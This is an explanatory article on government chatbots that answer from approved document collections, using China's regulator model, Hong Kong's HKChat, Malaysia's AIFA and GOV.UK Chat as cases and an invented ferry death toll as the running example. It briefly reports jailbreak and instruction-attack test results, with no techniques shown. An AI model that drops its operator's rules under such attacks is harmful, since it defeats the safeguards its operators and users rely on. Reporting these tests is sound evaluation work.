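# Chatbots grounded in state-approved sources, and what happens when those sources conflict with what the model learned in training

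## How a chatbot answers from approved documents

Some governments and official religious bodies run chatbots meant to answer only from an approved corpus, a set of texts the authority has chosen, such as state media reports, government circulars and collections of religious rulings. These chatbots usually combine a general-purpose language model, often built by a company in another country, with a system that searches the corpus. When a user asks a question, the search system finds relevant passages. The model receives these passages with the question and writes a reply. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They call an answer grounded when it depends on the supplied documents, usually with citations to them.

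The model has already learned from a great deal of other text, some of which contradicts the approved corpus. In an invented example, a government issues a communiqué after a ferry accident that puts the death toll at 12, and the communiqué goes into the corpus. Foreign newspapers reported 40 dead, and the model learned from their reports in training. When a citizen asks the government's chatbot how many people died, whether the reply contains 12 or 40 depends on how the parts of the system fit together and which of them the operator controls.

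### What the model has already learned

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them directly. If it has to complete "the capital of Peru is" often enough, it comes to produce "Lima". It likewise comes to produce "40" after a phrase about the ferry's death toll if enough articles carried that figure. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place.

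Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, also called parameters, without being given a document. Unlike a database, it has no entry for the ferry that a ministry could open and correct. Researchers have tried to change single facts by altering the weights, a method called knowledge editing. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that such edits can unintentionally change other facts and erase rarely mentioned ones.

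Retraining a model is harder than supplying it with documents, and many operators cannot do it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that retraining requires the model's weights, which customers cannot get for a commercial model they reach only over a network. Even with the weights, the cost grows with the amount of new text, and the training damages abilities the model already had. A ministry that rents a foreign base model (the trained model on which it builds its own chatbot) therefore has little control over what the model learned but a lot over which documents it receives.

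Controlling the documents is also cheap. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stores the first gigabyte of searchable material free and charges ten cents per gigabyte per day beyond that. According to *AIBots*, a page from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, public officers there can build a RAG chatbot on their own documents in under 15 minutes, and they had made 12,000 of them by February 2025. Readers can check a passage the chatbot cites, but nobody can check a model's weights that way. The operator can undo a mistake by deleting a file, although OpenAI notes that the deleted text may still appear in searches for a short while.

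*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term RAG, showed that a system's answers can change as soon as its documents are replaced, even though the model's weights stay the same. The system connected a fairly small model, with 400 million parameters, to a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million pieces. The researchers asked it who held each of 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia in the index, it named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named the 2018 office-holder 68% of the time. When the index came from the wrong year, the scores fell to 12% and 4%. Lewis and colleagues describe the index as a memory that people can read and write directly, which is most of its appeal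 to an authority with an official version of events.

The same paper also contains the limit of the method. On a standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues looked at the cases in which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero there. Theirs was right 11.8% of the time, because the generator could fall back on its weights. The formula behind one version of their system makes the reason plain:

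p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x; η) · p(y | x, z; θ)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the few passages that the search ranks highest. The search system, with parameters η, gives each passage a weight. The language model, with parameters θ, gives the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. An operator who controls the corpus decides which passages can appear in the sum, but every term still depends on θ, where the 40 is stored.

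**A closed index limits the text a model receives but does not remove what the model learned in training.** The 11.8% figure is a weak estimate for today's systems. Lewis and colleagues trained their model to work with its index, while most current systems attach an index to a frozen model, and current models store far more knowledge in their parameters. If anything, the share would probably be higher now.

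A single sentence can also mix the two kinds of knowledge. In one of the 2020 examples, the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway using retrieved passages. The passages helped it pick the right novels, but once it had produced the first word or so of a title, it could complete the rest from its weights. A chatbot answering a question about the ferry could likewise take the figure of 12 from the communiqué and the ship's safety record from old foreign journalism it was trained on, and the wording wouldn't show which part came from which source.

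### Preparing the corpus

The process has two stages, which Microsoft calls ingestion and inferencing. The operator first turns the approved documents into an index, before anyone asks a question. The chatbot then searches that index each time a user asks something.

Choosing which documents go into the index is the strongest control in the system, because the chatbot cannot retrieve a text that isn't there, whatever the user types. Labels allow finer control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing details such as authorship and timestamps with each text, and OpenAI's retrieval service lets an operator restrict a search to files with matching labels, such as a region or date. The software can then enforce a rule such as "transport ministry communiqués since January" without relying on the model to follow it.

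Next, software splits the documents into chunks so that a search can return usefully short passages. In the Wikipedia experiment a chunk was 100 words. The default is 1,024 tokens in Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a service for building such chatbots that Microsoft is now retiring. OpenAI lists 800 tokens for its file-search tool, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400. The way a document is split determines what text can reach the model together. Tang and colleagues observe that a fixed window often cuts the text in the middle of a thought. The communiqué's "12 dead" might land in one chunk and "as of Tuesday evening, with the search continuing" in the next. If the search returns only the first chunk, the model receives a provisional count as a final one. More careful methods use a language model to find where the topic shifts, or process the whole document before dividing it so that each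 chunk retains some information about the surrounding text. Both require extra computation.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Its developers trained it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. OpenAI's file-search tool uses 256 numbers per chunk. Code does the splitting and conversion every time, so both steps count as enforced. But operators rarely make the embedding model themselves, so they usually have to accept how it measures similarity between texts.

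### From the question to the passages

The router decides whether a message goes to retrieval. In a fixed pipeline, the designer has every message trigger a search. In an agentic system, the model chooses at run time whether to search, for what, and how often. Tang and colleagues treat this question of who decides as the main dividing line in current RAG. For an official chatbot, it determines whether the operator enforces a search or only requests one, as when the system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model) includes the words "always consult the official documents first".

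Some routers prompt the model to predict whether it can answer without searching, and search only if it predicts that it can't. Tang and colleagues object that these predictions are unreliable. Even accurate predictions wouldn't help a state operator, because the model can already produce an answer about the ferry, 40, and the router would therefore skip the search in exactly the case for which the operator built the index.

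Developers can also accidentally configure a chatbot to ignore its documents. In Microsoft's service, if a developer gives the model other tools and leaves tool choice on automatic, the software ignores the connected documents, even when the model uses no tool. OpenAI warns that in one of its agent products, asking for a web search in the prompt does nothing if the developer left the search tool out of the configuration.

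After routing, a model usually rewrites the user's message as a search query, because people do not phrase questions the way documents phrase answers. In OpenAI's example, "How do I file a complaint about a service issue?" becomes "service complaint filing process". Microsoft's service also uses the earlier conversation, so "and how many died?" can become a query about the ferry. Another technique, HyDE, has the model write a hypothetical answer and searches for passages that resemble it, on the theory that answers look more like documents than questions do. This allows what the model learned in training to influence the search. The hypothetical answer about the ferry would quite likely contain the number 40, and the search would then favour passages that resemble a report of 40 deaths. The operator can ask for a neutral query but has no sure way of getting one, although it can ensure that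 every query runs only against the closed index.

The search system converts the query into a vector q with the same embedding model and compares it with the vector d of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number of q times the first number of d, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on direction. For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

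An example in OpenAI's guide shows how cosine similarity can find relevant text that word matching would miss. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0.65, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about Neil Armstrong scores 0.43. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 0.28, although it shares the most words with the question. Cosine similarity handles rare names and identifiers poorly, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results. A reranker, another model that compares the results with the query more closely, may then reorder them.

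The search scores documents by their relevance to the question and doesn't check whether they are true. An official communiqué reporting 12 deaths and a foreign report of 40 would score about equally well for the citizen's question, since both are about deaths in the same accident. The search returns the official version because the foreign one isn't in the index.

Then the software applies a cut-off. Suppose the operator has set it at 0.75 and the search for the ferry's death toll brings up three passages:

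| Passage in the approved corpus | Cosine similarity | Result at a cut-off of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Official communiqué, with 12 dead | 0.82 | Goes to the model |
| State news agency report on the rescue, with no death toll | 0.78 | Goes to the model |
| Ferry company timetable | 0.41 | Discarded |

The cut-off keeps the timetable from reaching the model, regardless of how the model's instructions are worded. But the 0.75 threshold is arbitrary. In the moon example, it would have excluded the correct passage, which scored 0.65. Scores also vary with the embedding model and the user's wording. If the citizen asks in dialect and the communiqué scores 0.71, the cut-off excludes it, and the model receives nothing from the corpus even though the corpus contains the answer.

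The default cut-off varies widely between products. Microsoft's service has a "strictness" setting from 1 to 5, with 3 as the default. It passes on five chunks by default, and Microsoft warns that too many can distract the model. OpenAI's file-search tool has a default minimum score of 0, so in effect the only limit is on the number of chunks (20) until the operator sets a cut-off.

### From the passages to the answer

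The software then combines the operator's instructions, the remaining passages, the conversation so far and the new question into the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers. The software can also remove duplicates and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests, prefer more recent sources. The operator typically instructs the model to answer only from these passages, cite one for every claim, and say so if the passages do not contain the answer.

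The software controls which passages are in the context, but it cannot guarantee that the model will use only those passages. Microsoft's service has an option called "Limit responses to your data", which the documentation says "encourages" the model to do so. Microsoft also writes that the system message "is only guidance" and that the model may not follow every instruction, because earlier training has primed it for behaviours such as objectivity and avoiding controversial statements. This caveat hardly matters for a company helpdesk, but when a government wants its own account of a disputed event repeated as fact, its instructions may conflict with the vendor's training.

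In *Filtering Response from Azure Open AI Own Data*, a 2024 question on Microsoft's support forum, Muhammed Ashiq complained that answers from outside the documents still appeared with the restriction on. A Microsoft moderator suggested a stricter filter on the documents and an extra line in the system message. The filter affects only which passages reach the model, and the extra line is only another request to the model. A single complaint cannot show how common the problem is, but this one is consistent with the documentation.

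For each token, the model computes probabilities from the whole context and all of its weights at once, with no step that separates the two kinds of knowledge. The context makes 12 more likely, and the weights make 40 more likely. Context-following, or giving the context's answer when it conflicts with parametric knowledge, is a tendency that varies from case to case. Augenstein cites studies in which models often ignored the supplied text when it conflicted with their training, though her own group found this rarer with real retrieved documents than with artificial ones.

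Citations come last, and it is easy to overestimate what they show. Anthropic guarantees in *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, that each citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. This rules out invented references, which are common when a model writes citations on its own, but the cited passage may still not support the claim. For example, a reply that 40 people died, with a working link to the communiqué, would satisfy the guarantee even if the communiqué gave a different number.

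An operator has to compare an answer's claims with the retrieved passages to catch unsupported ones. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline with a module that does this. The pipeline supplies five chunks of text per question, and the module checks each claim in the answer, eight on average, against the retrieved text. The module works on saved answers, so it measures unsupported claims only after the fact. To keep those claims from reaching users, the check would have to run before the reply is sent and be able to block it. Such checkers are often language models themselves, so they also make mistakes.

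An operator who finds a 40 in the logs also needs to know where it came from. Tang and colleagues note that a test that scores only final answers does not distinguish cases where the model ignored the evidence from cases where the search never found it. The remedy for the first problem is a better prompt or model, and the remedy for the second is better chunking or a lower cut-off. A careful operator therefore records both what the search returned for each question and what the model wrote.

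### Three ways to restrict the sources

"It answers from official sources" can describe three quite different designs, and announcements seldom make clear which one is meant.

In a closed index, the operator stores its own copies of the documents, and the chatbot searches only those. The chatbot can't find a new communiqué until someone adds it. The ferry example uses this design, which gives the operator control over individual texts.

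With an allow-list, the model instead searches the web using an ordinary search tool that returns results only from listed domains. OpenAI's version accepts up to 100 domains and includes their subdomains; the sample list in its documentation includes the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. New pages on listed sites become searchable without any work by the operator, but the operator approves whole sites rather than single pages. If the foreign ministry's website is on the list and hosts a review of the international press that quotes the figure of 40 in order to rebut it, the search can return that page. The model can also answer without searching unless the developer forces it to search. The filter itself may also fail. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that domains on a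 block-list, which is meant to exclude them, appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. That is one person's test of a different setting, but it is reason enough to test a filter before relying on it.

The loosest design is open web search with a preference for official sites. The model can still reach everything on the web, and the preference may be only a sentence in the prompt. An example prompt in OpenAI's documentation includes an instruction to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations and regulators. Building the preference into the search engine's ranking would be firmer, but a foreign report could still appear lower in the results and enter the model's context alongside an official statement.

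The figure 40 can reach the reply in different ways, depending on what the chatbot can search. With open search, it can come from an ordinary search result. With an allow-list, it can come from an approved site that quotes it or from the model's weights. With a closed index whose documents all agree on a different figure, it can come only from the weights or the user's question.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

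A disagreement between 12 and 40 is a knowledge conflict. In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted such conflicts by where the two contradictory claims are found. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) builds on their scheme to study AI agents whose stored memories contradict their stored procedures.

The main kind of conflict for a state chatbot is context-memory conflict, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Here, the communiqué in the prompt gives 12, while the weights encode 40. Xu and colleagues consider such conflicts inevitable in RAG, because new documents keep arriving while the weights stay fixed. The two main causes they name are changes in the world since training, in which case the model should follow the document, and false information planted in the document, in which case it should not. The ministry would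 class the ferry case as the first and the foreign newspapers as the second, but nothing in the communiqué's text shows the model which cause applies.

Whether such a conflict exists depends on the model. Xu and colleagues note that researchers building test sets have to pick questions to which the model under test has a contrary answer. The same applies to a deployed chatbot. If the ferry sank after the base model's training ended, the model never learned the figure of 40, so the communiqué has nothing to override. When the operator moves to a newer base model trained on text that includes the foreign reports, a conflict appears even though the approved documents have not changed.

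Inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two pieces of text in the context. Suppose the news agency report, which scored 0.78, had given a later count of 15 after divers found three more bodies. Both passages would be official and above the cut-off, so the model would have to reconcile them or choose one. A closed index doesn't prevent this, and a large corpus that an authority has built up over decades probably contains many such conflicts. Xu and colleagues also count the user's messages as context. A citizen who pastes in a foreign article and asks whether it is accurate therefore creates an inter-context conflict between the article's count of 40 and the official 12, which the authority could not have avoided by approving different documents.

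The remaining kind, intra-memory conflict, can occur without any approved documents. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the term for a model that gives different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data disagreed. Some articles in the training data may have repeated the communiqué's figure of 12, while others reported 40. "How many people died in the ferry accident?" might then produce 40, and "What was the official toll of the sinking?" might produce 12. The language of the question can also matter, since the model may have learned about the accident from one set of newspapers in English and another in the national language. If an operator asks the bare model once, gets 12 and concludes that there is nothing to override, a different wording might still produce 40.

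## Chatbots built on official media and government documents

Governments have built official chatbots in quite different ways. Developers in Hong Kong and Britain have published technical descriptions of theirs, but outsiders have to rely on announcements and press reports to infer how the systems in mainland China and Malaysia use their documents.

| Chatbot | Operator, which chose the documents | Documents | Base model | Users | Retrieval |
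|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulator's model | Research institute of the national internet regulator | Six databases mostly on information technology, one on Xi Jinping Thought | A domestic open-source model | Institute staff | Inferred |
| HKChat | Government-funded research centre in Hong Kong | Its own databases, plus Google and Bing | DeepSeek, with further training | The public | Documented |
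| AIFA | Malaysia's communications regulator | Official sources, including a government fact-checking site | Unclear | The public | Inferred |
| GOV.UK Chat | Britain's Government Digital Service | About 100,000 pages from the government website | Claude, without further training | Users of the GOV.UK app | Documented |

### The Chinese regulator's seven databases

In May 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, announced a language model from its research institute. Zhuang reported in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* that its core content was the president's official political philosophy, together with selected cyberspace themes that fit the government's narrative. The model covered more than the headlines suggested. According to the Taipei Times, six of its seven databases held CAC material mostly about information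 technology. Staff could use the model to answer questions, outline reports, summarise texts and translate between Chinese and English. The institute presented it mainly as a demonstration for cybersecurity and IT research.

Reports differed on how the chatbot used the databases. The Taipei Times wrote that it was "trained on" them, while The Decoder described a curated knowledge base, which would be a different system. If the institute trained the model on the president's speeches, it changed the weights, and the change could affect answers on any subject, including subjects unrelated to politics. If an official whose texts were in the collection later fell from favour, the institute would have to retrain the model to remove their influence, and even that might not fully work.

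If the institute used a searchable knowledge base, it could delete the official's texts the same afternoon. The weights would stay as the base model's developer left them, so the institute would have much less influence over answers when the search found nothing. The chatbot would also keep whatever the base model had learned about Chinese politics from other sources.

The announcement fits the knowledge-base reading better. The CAC's magazine wrote that users "can choose different categories of knowledge bases" when they ask a question. Software can easily switch between indexes, but a user cannot choose which part of a model's training applies. A staff member who picked an IT database would presumably get no passages from Xi Jinping Thought. This is still an inference, since the institute could also have trained the model on the same texts.

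The magazine also claimed that the authority of the corpus ensures the quality of the output. That doesn't follow under either reading, because a model can misstate an authoritative passage even when it is in the context. Outsiders couldn't check the claim because the institute kept the finished system closed, though it was reportedly built on a registered domestic open-source model. Zhuang described the system as still in internal testing. *Trained on «Xi Jinping's opinion». China launches new chatbot* (Danshyna, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the regulator's research centre was using the model and that a wider release would come later. It is unclear whether that release happened.

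The Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission have since issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover the use of large models across government. The guidelines don't recommend a provider or specify how an agency should choose its base model. Two agencies with identical official documents could therefore end up with chatbots whose base models learned quite different things in training.

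Commercial chatbots in mainland China also give official answers, but that alone doesn't show that they use an official corpus. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three of them, including Baidu's chatbot and Alibaba's Qwen. The testers set each account's location to New York and its language to simplified Chinese, then asked all three the same questions. The paper reports that all three kept strictly to Beijing's narratives, above all on the political system. Chinese companies must follow strict censorship rules, and they could produce this result by filtering the training data, rewarding approved answers in later training, restricting the search or blocking replies before they reach the user.

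An archive of official media could contribute in two of these ways. In the ferry accident example, if a company adds thousands of state news reports to its training data, the official figure of 12 appears there more often, and the model becomes more likely to produce it without a search. If the company puts the same reports in a search index, the figure reaches the model only when the search finds it. The citizen might read the same sentence in both cases, so a test that records only answers can't show which method the company used.

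### HKGAI V1 and HKChat in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has published much more, and its developers did change the weights. The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Centre (HKGAI), led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, opened in October 2023 with money from a government innovation programme. The government estimated the centre's costs at about HK$235 million (US$30 million), according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025). The centre launched its model, HKGAI V1, in February 2025. More than 70 government departments had begun trials by then, according to Liu's *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek*.

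HKChat, a free public app that runs on the centre's model, followed in November 2025. It covers topics such as bus arrivals, the weather and local laws, in Cantonese, Mandarin and English. 谢 (2026) reported more than 500,000 registrations within 40 days in *香港故事丨AI“香港仔”来了*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. The centre has since changed the model's base, and the third version, from June 2026, builds on DeepSeek V4, as Shen reported in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*. The published tests concern the first version, so their results may not hold for the current app.

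*HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the centre adapted DeepSeek, a Chinese open-source model, using full-parameter fine-tuning, which can adjust all 685 billion of the model's weights. The researchers first collected questions and answers on Hong Kong values, along with some on mathematics, coding and science, and local annotators corrected the answers. The researchers then trained a second model, HKValue-Aligner, to make similar corrections and used it to rewrite a much larger number of answers, so a fairly small group of annotators could influence far more answers than they read. The rewriting produced pairs of original and corrected answers, from which a reward model can learn to score the corrected answer higher.

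In the last step the main model learned to write answers that score well. In slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is a question, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score, averaged over many questions and answers. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from what they were before this training, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that change. With β at zero, the model could start producing odd text that happens to score well, while a very large β would leave the model nearly unchanged.

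The penalty keeps the model coherent, but also close to DeepSeek. Han and colleagues accept that the model's abilities and biases are "predetermined by its original training". HKGAI V1 scored 90.4 on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, against 90.8 for DeepSeek-R1, so the fine-tuning seems to have left most of DeepSeek's knowledge in place. If DeepSeek had learned that 40 people died on the ferry, HKGAI V1 would probably still contain that figure, unless the corrections covered the accident.

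The retrieval system is less restricted than one might expect of a government project. An intent classifier sorts the question, another component improves the query, and the search then draws on the centre's own databases and on external tools including Google and Bing. A Google search could return a foreign newspaper's report on the ferry, so the chatbot's sources aren't strictly an approved corpus. A moderation stage checks inputs and outputs, and the developers rely much more on this and on fine-tuning than on limiting the search to control what the chatbot does with such a report.

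Han and colleagues tested the result on 100 sensitive questions about matters such as historical events, social movements and freedom of expression. They ran the model with and without retrieval and compared it with DeepSeek V3:

| Result | HKGAI V1 with retrieval | HKGAI V1 alone | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 0% | 13% | 56% |
| Answer rated accurate, culturally sensitive and unbiased | 100% | 87% | 44% |
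| Stock "red-leaning" political statement | 0% | 13% | Not given |

The middle column adds up to 113%, so some answers must count twice, most likely because the model refused by reciting a stock political statement. The version with retrieval answered every question and, according to the same table, avoided "hard red lines", while the version without retrieval did not avoid them. Perhaps the retrieved passages gave the model acceptable wording for topics it would otherwise have dodged. But the retrieval pipeline includes the moderation stage, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

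The perfect score also depends on the developers' criteria for a good answer, which included political appropriateness. In a related test with 300 adversarial questions, they defined a "safe" answer as ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong. On the sensitive Hong Kong questions in that test, HKGAI V1 gave safe answers 79% of the time. Kimi, a mainland chatbot, gave safe answers 53% of the time and stock refusals another 42%. ChatGPT scored 10.7%. Some of ChatGPT's "unsafe" answers may have been dangerous or false, but others may have been accurate statements that this standard does not permit. The percentages don't distinguish between the two.

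On instruction attacks, in which a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its rules, 16.5% of HKGAI V1's answers were unsafe, compared with 6% for Kimi and 8% for ChatGPT. Han and colleagues suspect that their training introduced new weaknesses. They also admit that their annotators may not represent the range of opinion in Hong Kong, which is a serious limitation for a project that claims to encode the city's values. They are also careless with some figures. At one point they describe their model as the best on a legal safety test, with 80.1%, but their own table gives it 80.0% and GPT-4o 80.3%.

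No one outside the centre seems to have published a comparable test of HKChat, but there is some evidence about DeepSeek, the model it is based on. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) recounts that Hong Kong Free Press asked DeepSeek's own app about the 2019 protests and the status of Taiwan in January 2025, and the answers echoed Beijing's line. The Hong Kong version may behave differently after so much retraining. Clips on social media are unreliable evidence. Annie Lab's *Misleading* (2025) established that one clip, which supposedly showed the government's chatbot in autumn 2025, actually showed ByteDance's Doubao. The city's technology minister vouched for HKGAI V1's safety, but the South China Morning Post noted that he relied on an undisclosed report.

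### Malaysia's fact-checking assistant

AIFA, the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant, is supposed to help users find out whether a claim they have seen online and sent to it is true. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched it on 28 January 2025. Bernama's *SEBENARNYA.MY CHATBOT AIFA LAUNCHED TO COMBAT FAKE NEWS* (2025) names the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the industry regulator, as the body in charge. Anyone can use AIFA in Malay, English, Mandarin or Tamil, through WhatsApp or the government's fact-checking portal, Sebenarnya.my.

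Few technical details are available. The New Straits Times (2025) reported that the chatbot uses algorithms to cross-check information with "reliable sources". According to an opinion piece in Free Malaysia Today (2025), AIFA draws on a knowledge base of verified information from official sources such as Sebenarnya.my, and suggests credible sources if it has no answer. This sounds like retrieval, but neither article identifies the base model or lists all the sources. A user who gets no answer can't easily tell whether officials have found nothing wrong with a claim or have never looked at it.

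The objections came within hours. Free Malaysia Today's *CIJ wants ‘disinformation’ to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot* (2025) quotes Wathshlah Naidu, director of the Centre for Independent Journalism, who wanted safeguards to stop the government from becoming "the sole arbiter of what is the truth". She asked for a clear definition of disinformation and for details of how the commission would moderate the chatbot. Without these, she argued, officials could use AIFA to control the prevailing story, and any bias towards the government would make the public lose trust in it.

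In a letter published a week later as The Star's *How the Malaysian government's chatbot Aifa should be deployed* (2025), her organisation nonetheless called the chatbot a positive step against disinformation, especially on private messaging apps. The centre praised its range of languages but noted that the ethnic languages of Sabah and Sarawak were missing. Radzi Razak of the journalists' group Gerakan Media Merdeka was more sceptical of the whole approach. In Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025), he warned against relying on a chatbot for a problem that often stems from politics and poor media literacy.

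Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy* reports that the MCMC has promised to add new reference sources, study what users ask and write guidelines on AIFA's role. More sources should help with gaps and outdated entries, but the commission would still pick the sources, which is what Naidu objected to. Addressing her objection would require something like an outside body with a say over the corpus, or at least a public list of its contents.

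### GOV.UK Chat and its pilots

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built GOV.UK Chat because people struggle to find the right page among tens of thousands. Users can ask about childcare support, driving or income tax, and the chatbot answers from published guidance and links to the pages it used.

Its design resembles the closed index described earlier. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of the system from October 2025, the site has more than 700,000 pages. Filters remove document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving roughly 100,000 pages. Software splits these by heading into about 700,000 chunks. Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text for indexing, so the chatbot can keep up with a new tax threshold without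 retraining. *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived government page on the project, gives these frequent updates as the reason retrieval works better here than fine-tuning.

At the time of the record, the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and GDS did no training of its own. The system "specifically requests" that the model ignore what it learned in training, but, as in any RAG system, this instruction does not guarantee that the model will do so.

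GDS backs up the request with other controls. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a model first classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. One guardrail can block a question before the system writes anything. Another checks the finished answer before users see it and withholds it if it fails. The official record mentions checks for advice, language, tone and quality. These would catch a reply that tells someone which benefit to claim, but they might miss a wrong figure in a polite answer.

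The Government Digital Service (2024) invited 1,000 people to try a prototype chatbot in late 2023. Nearly 70% found its answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what the team wanted for a government site. In the first of two later pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people used the chatbot inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools score the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. Many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question. The team also says the chatbot does better than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but the post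 gives no figures for them.

The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within the scope of the guidance. The team had noticed that people sometimes got no answer because their question was ambiguous, so it let the chatbot ask what they meant. If the 90% accuracy applies to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). These figures exclude out-of-scope questions, which the chatbot declines by design, so the share of all questions that go unanswered is presumably higher than the 12% for in-scope questions.

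The chatbot's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to jailbreak it, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. In a survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. But GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app study, consistent with those percentages representing 33 and 29 people, so the true shares could easily be more than ten points higher or lower. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users wanted them faster.

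The Government Digital Service (GDS) quietly gave app users access to the chatbot on 26 March 2026 and announced the launch on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The most popular subjects were tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

### Arguments for and against official grounding

GOV.UK Chat shows the advantages of grounding a chatbot in official sources. A general assistant may have learned last year's childcare rules from a newspaper or a forum post, and it may state them confidently. An index that follows the government's publishing system can have the new rules almost at once. The reader gets a link to the page, and if the page is wrong, a department is responsible for it and can correct it for everyone. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake that a model learned in training.

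A defender could add that no chatbot is neutral, because each reflects someone's choice of texts, and that a commercial developer's choice is usually much harder to inspect than public web pages. I think this argument holds for GOV.UK Chat, where anyone can read the guidance. It is weaker for the Chinese regulator's model, whose databases outsiders couldn't examine, and for AIFA, whose list of sources is unclear.

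The main objection to such a corpus is what it leaves out. Suppose a foreign agency has investigated the ferry accident and found that the ship was overloaded. If the approved documents don't mention the investigation, the chatbot can give a fluent, well-cited account of the sinking in which every sentence is true but none mentions the overloading. A check for unsupported claims would miss the omission because it examines only what the answer contains. A newspaper reader might come across a rival account elsewhere in the paper, but a chatbot limited to a closed index can retrieve one only if the authority has included it.

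The usual accuracy scores don't detect this either. GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, which is sensible for its purpose, but a ministry using the same method would mark the figure of 12 deaths as accurate because it appears in the communiqué. The score measures how faithfully the chatbot reproduces the corpus, so it reflects the truth only to the extent that the corpus is true and reasonably complete.

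How much this matters depends mostly on the question. The government sets the conditions for free childcare, so its guidance is usually the best evidence of what they are, though a page may be out of date or a court may later reject the department's reading of the law. But the government can only report how many people drowned, and it may have reasons to prefer a low number. Relying on official sources is therefore much easier to defend for GOV.UK Chat, which sticks to guidance, than for a fact-checker like AIFA, which may have to check claims about the government that runs it.

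An official name can also make people less careful. The Government Digital Service (2024) found that some users in earlier tests of GOV.UK Chat believed its answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. In response, the team explained during sign-up that such systems can state false things confidently. A government that wants people to believe its version of events has less reason to add that warning.

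Independent testing would help, and it has begun for public services. The ODI, a British data institute, has released CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark anyone can use to test how reliably language models answer citizens' questions about government. A similar benchmark for disputed political events would be much harder to build, because its authors would first have to agree on the correct answers.

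## Chatbots built on official religious rulings

A fatwa is a scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law, and the scholar who gives it is called a mufti. Egypt has had a government body for this work, Dar al-Ifta, since 1895. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, it requires a mufti to be a Muslim of sound mind and upright character who is honest, alert and able to derive rulings himself.

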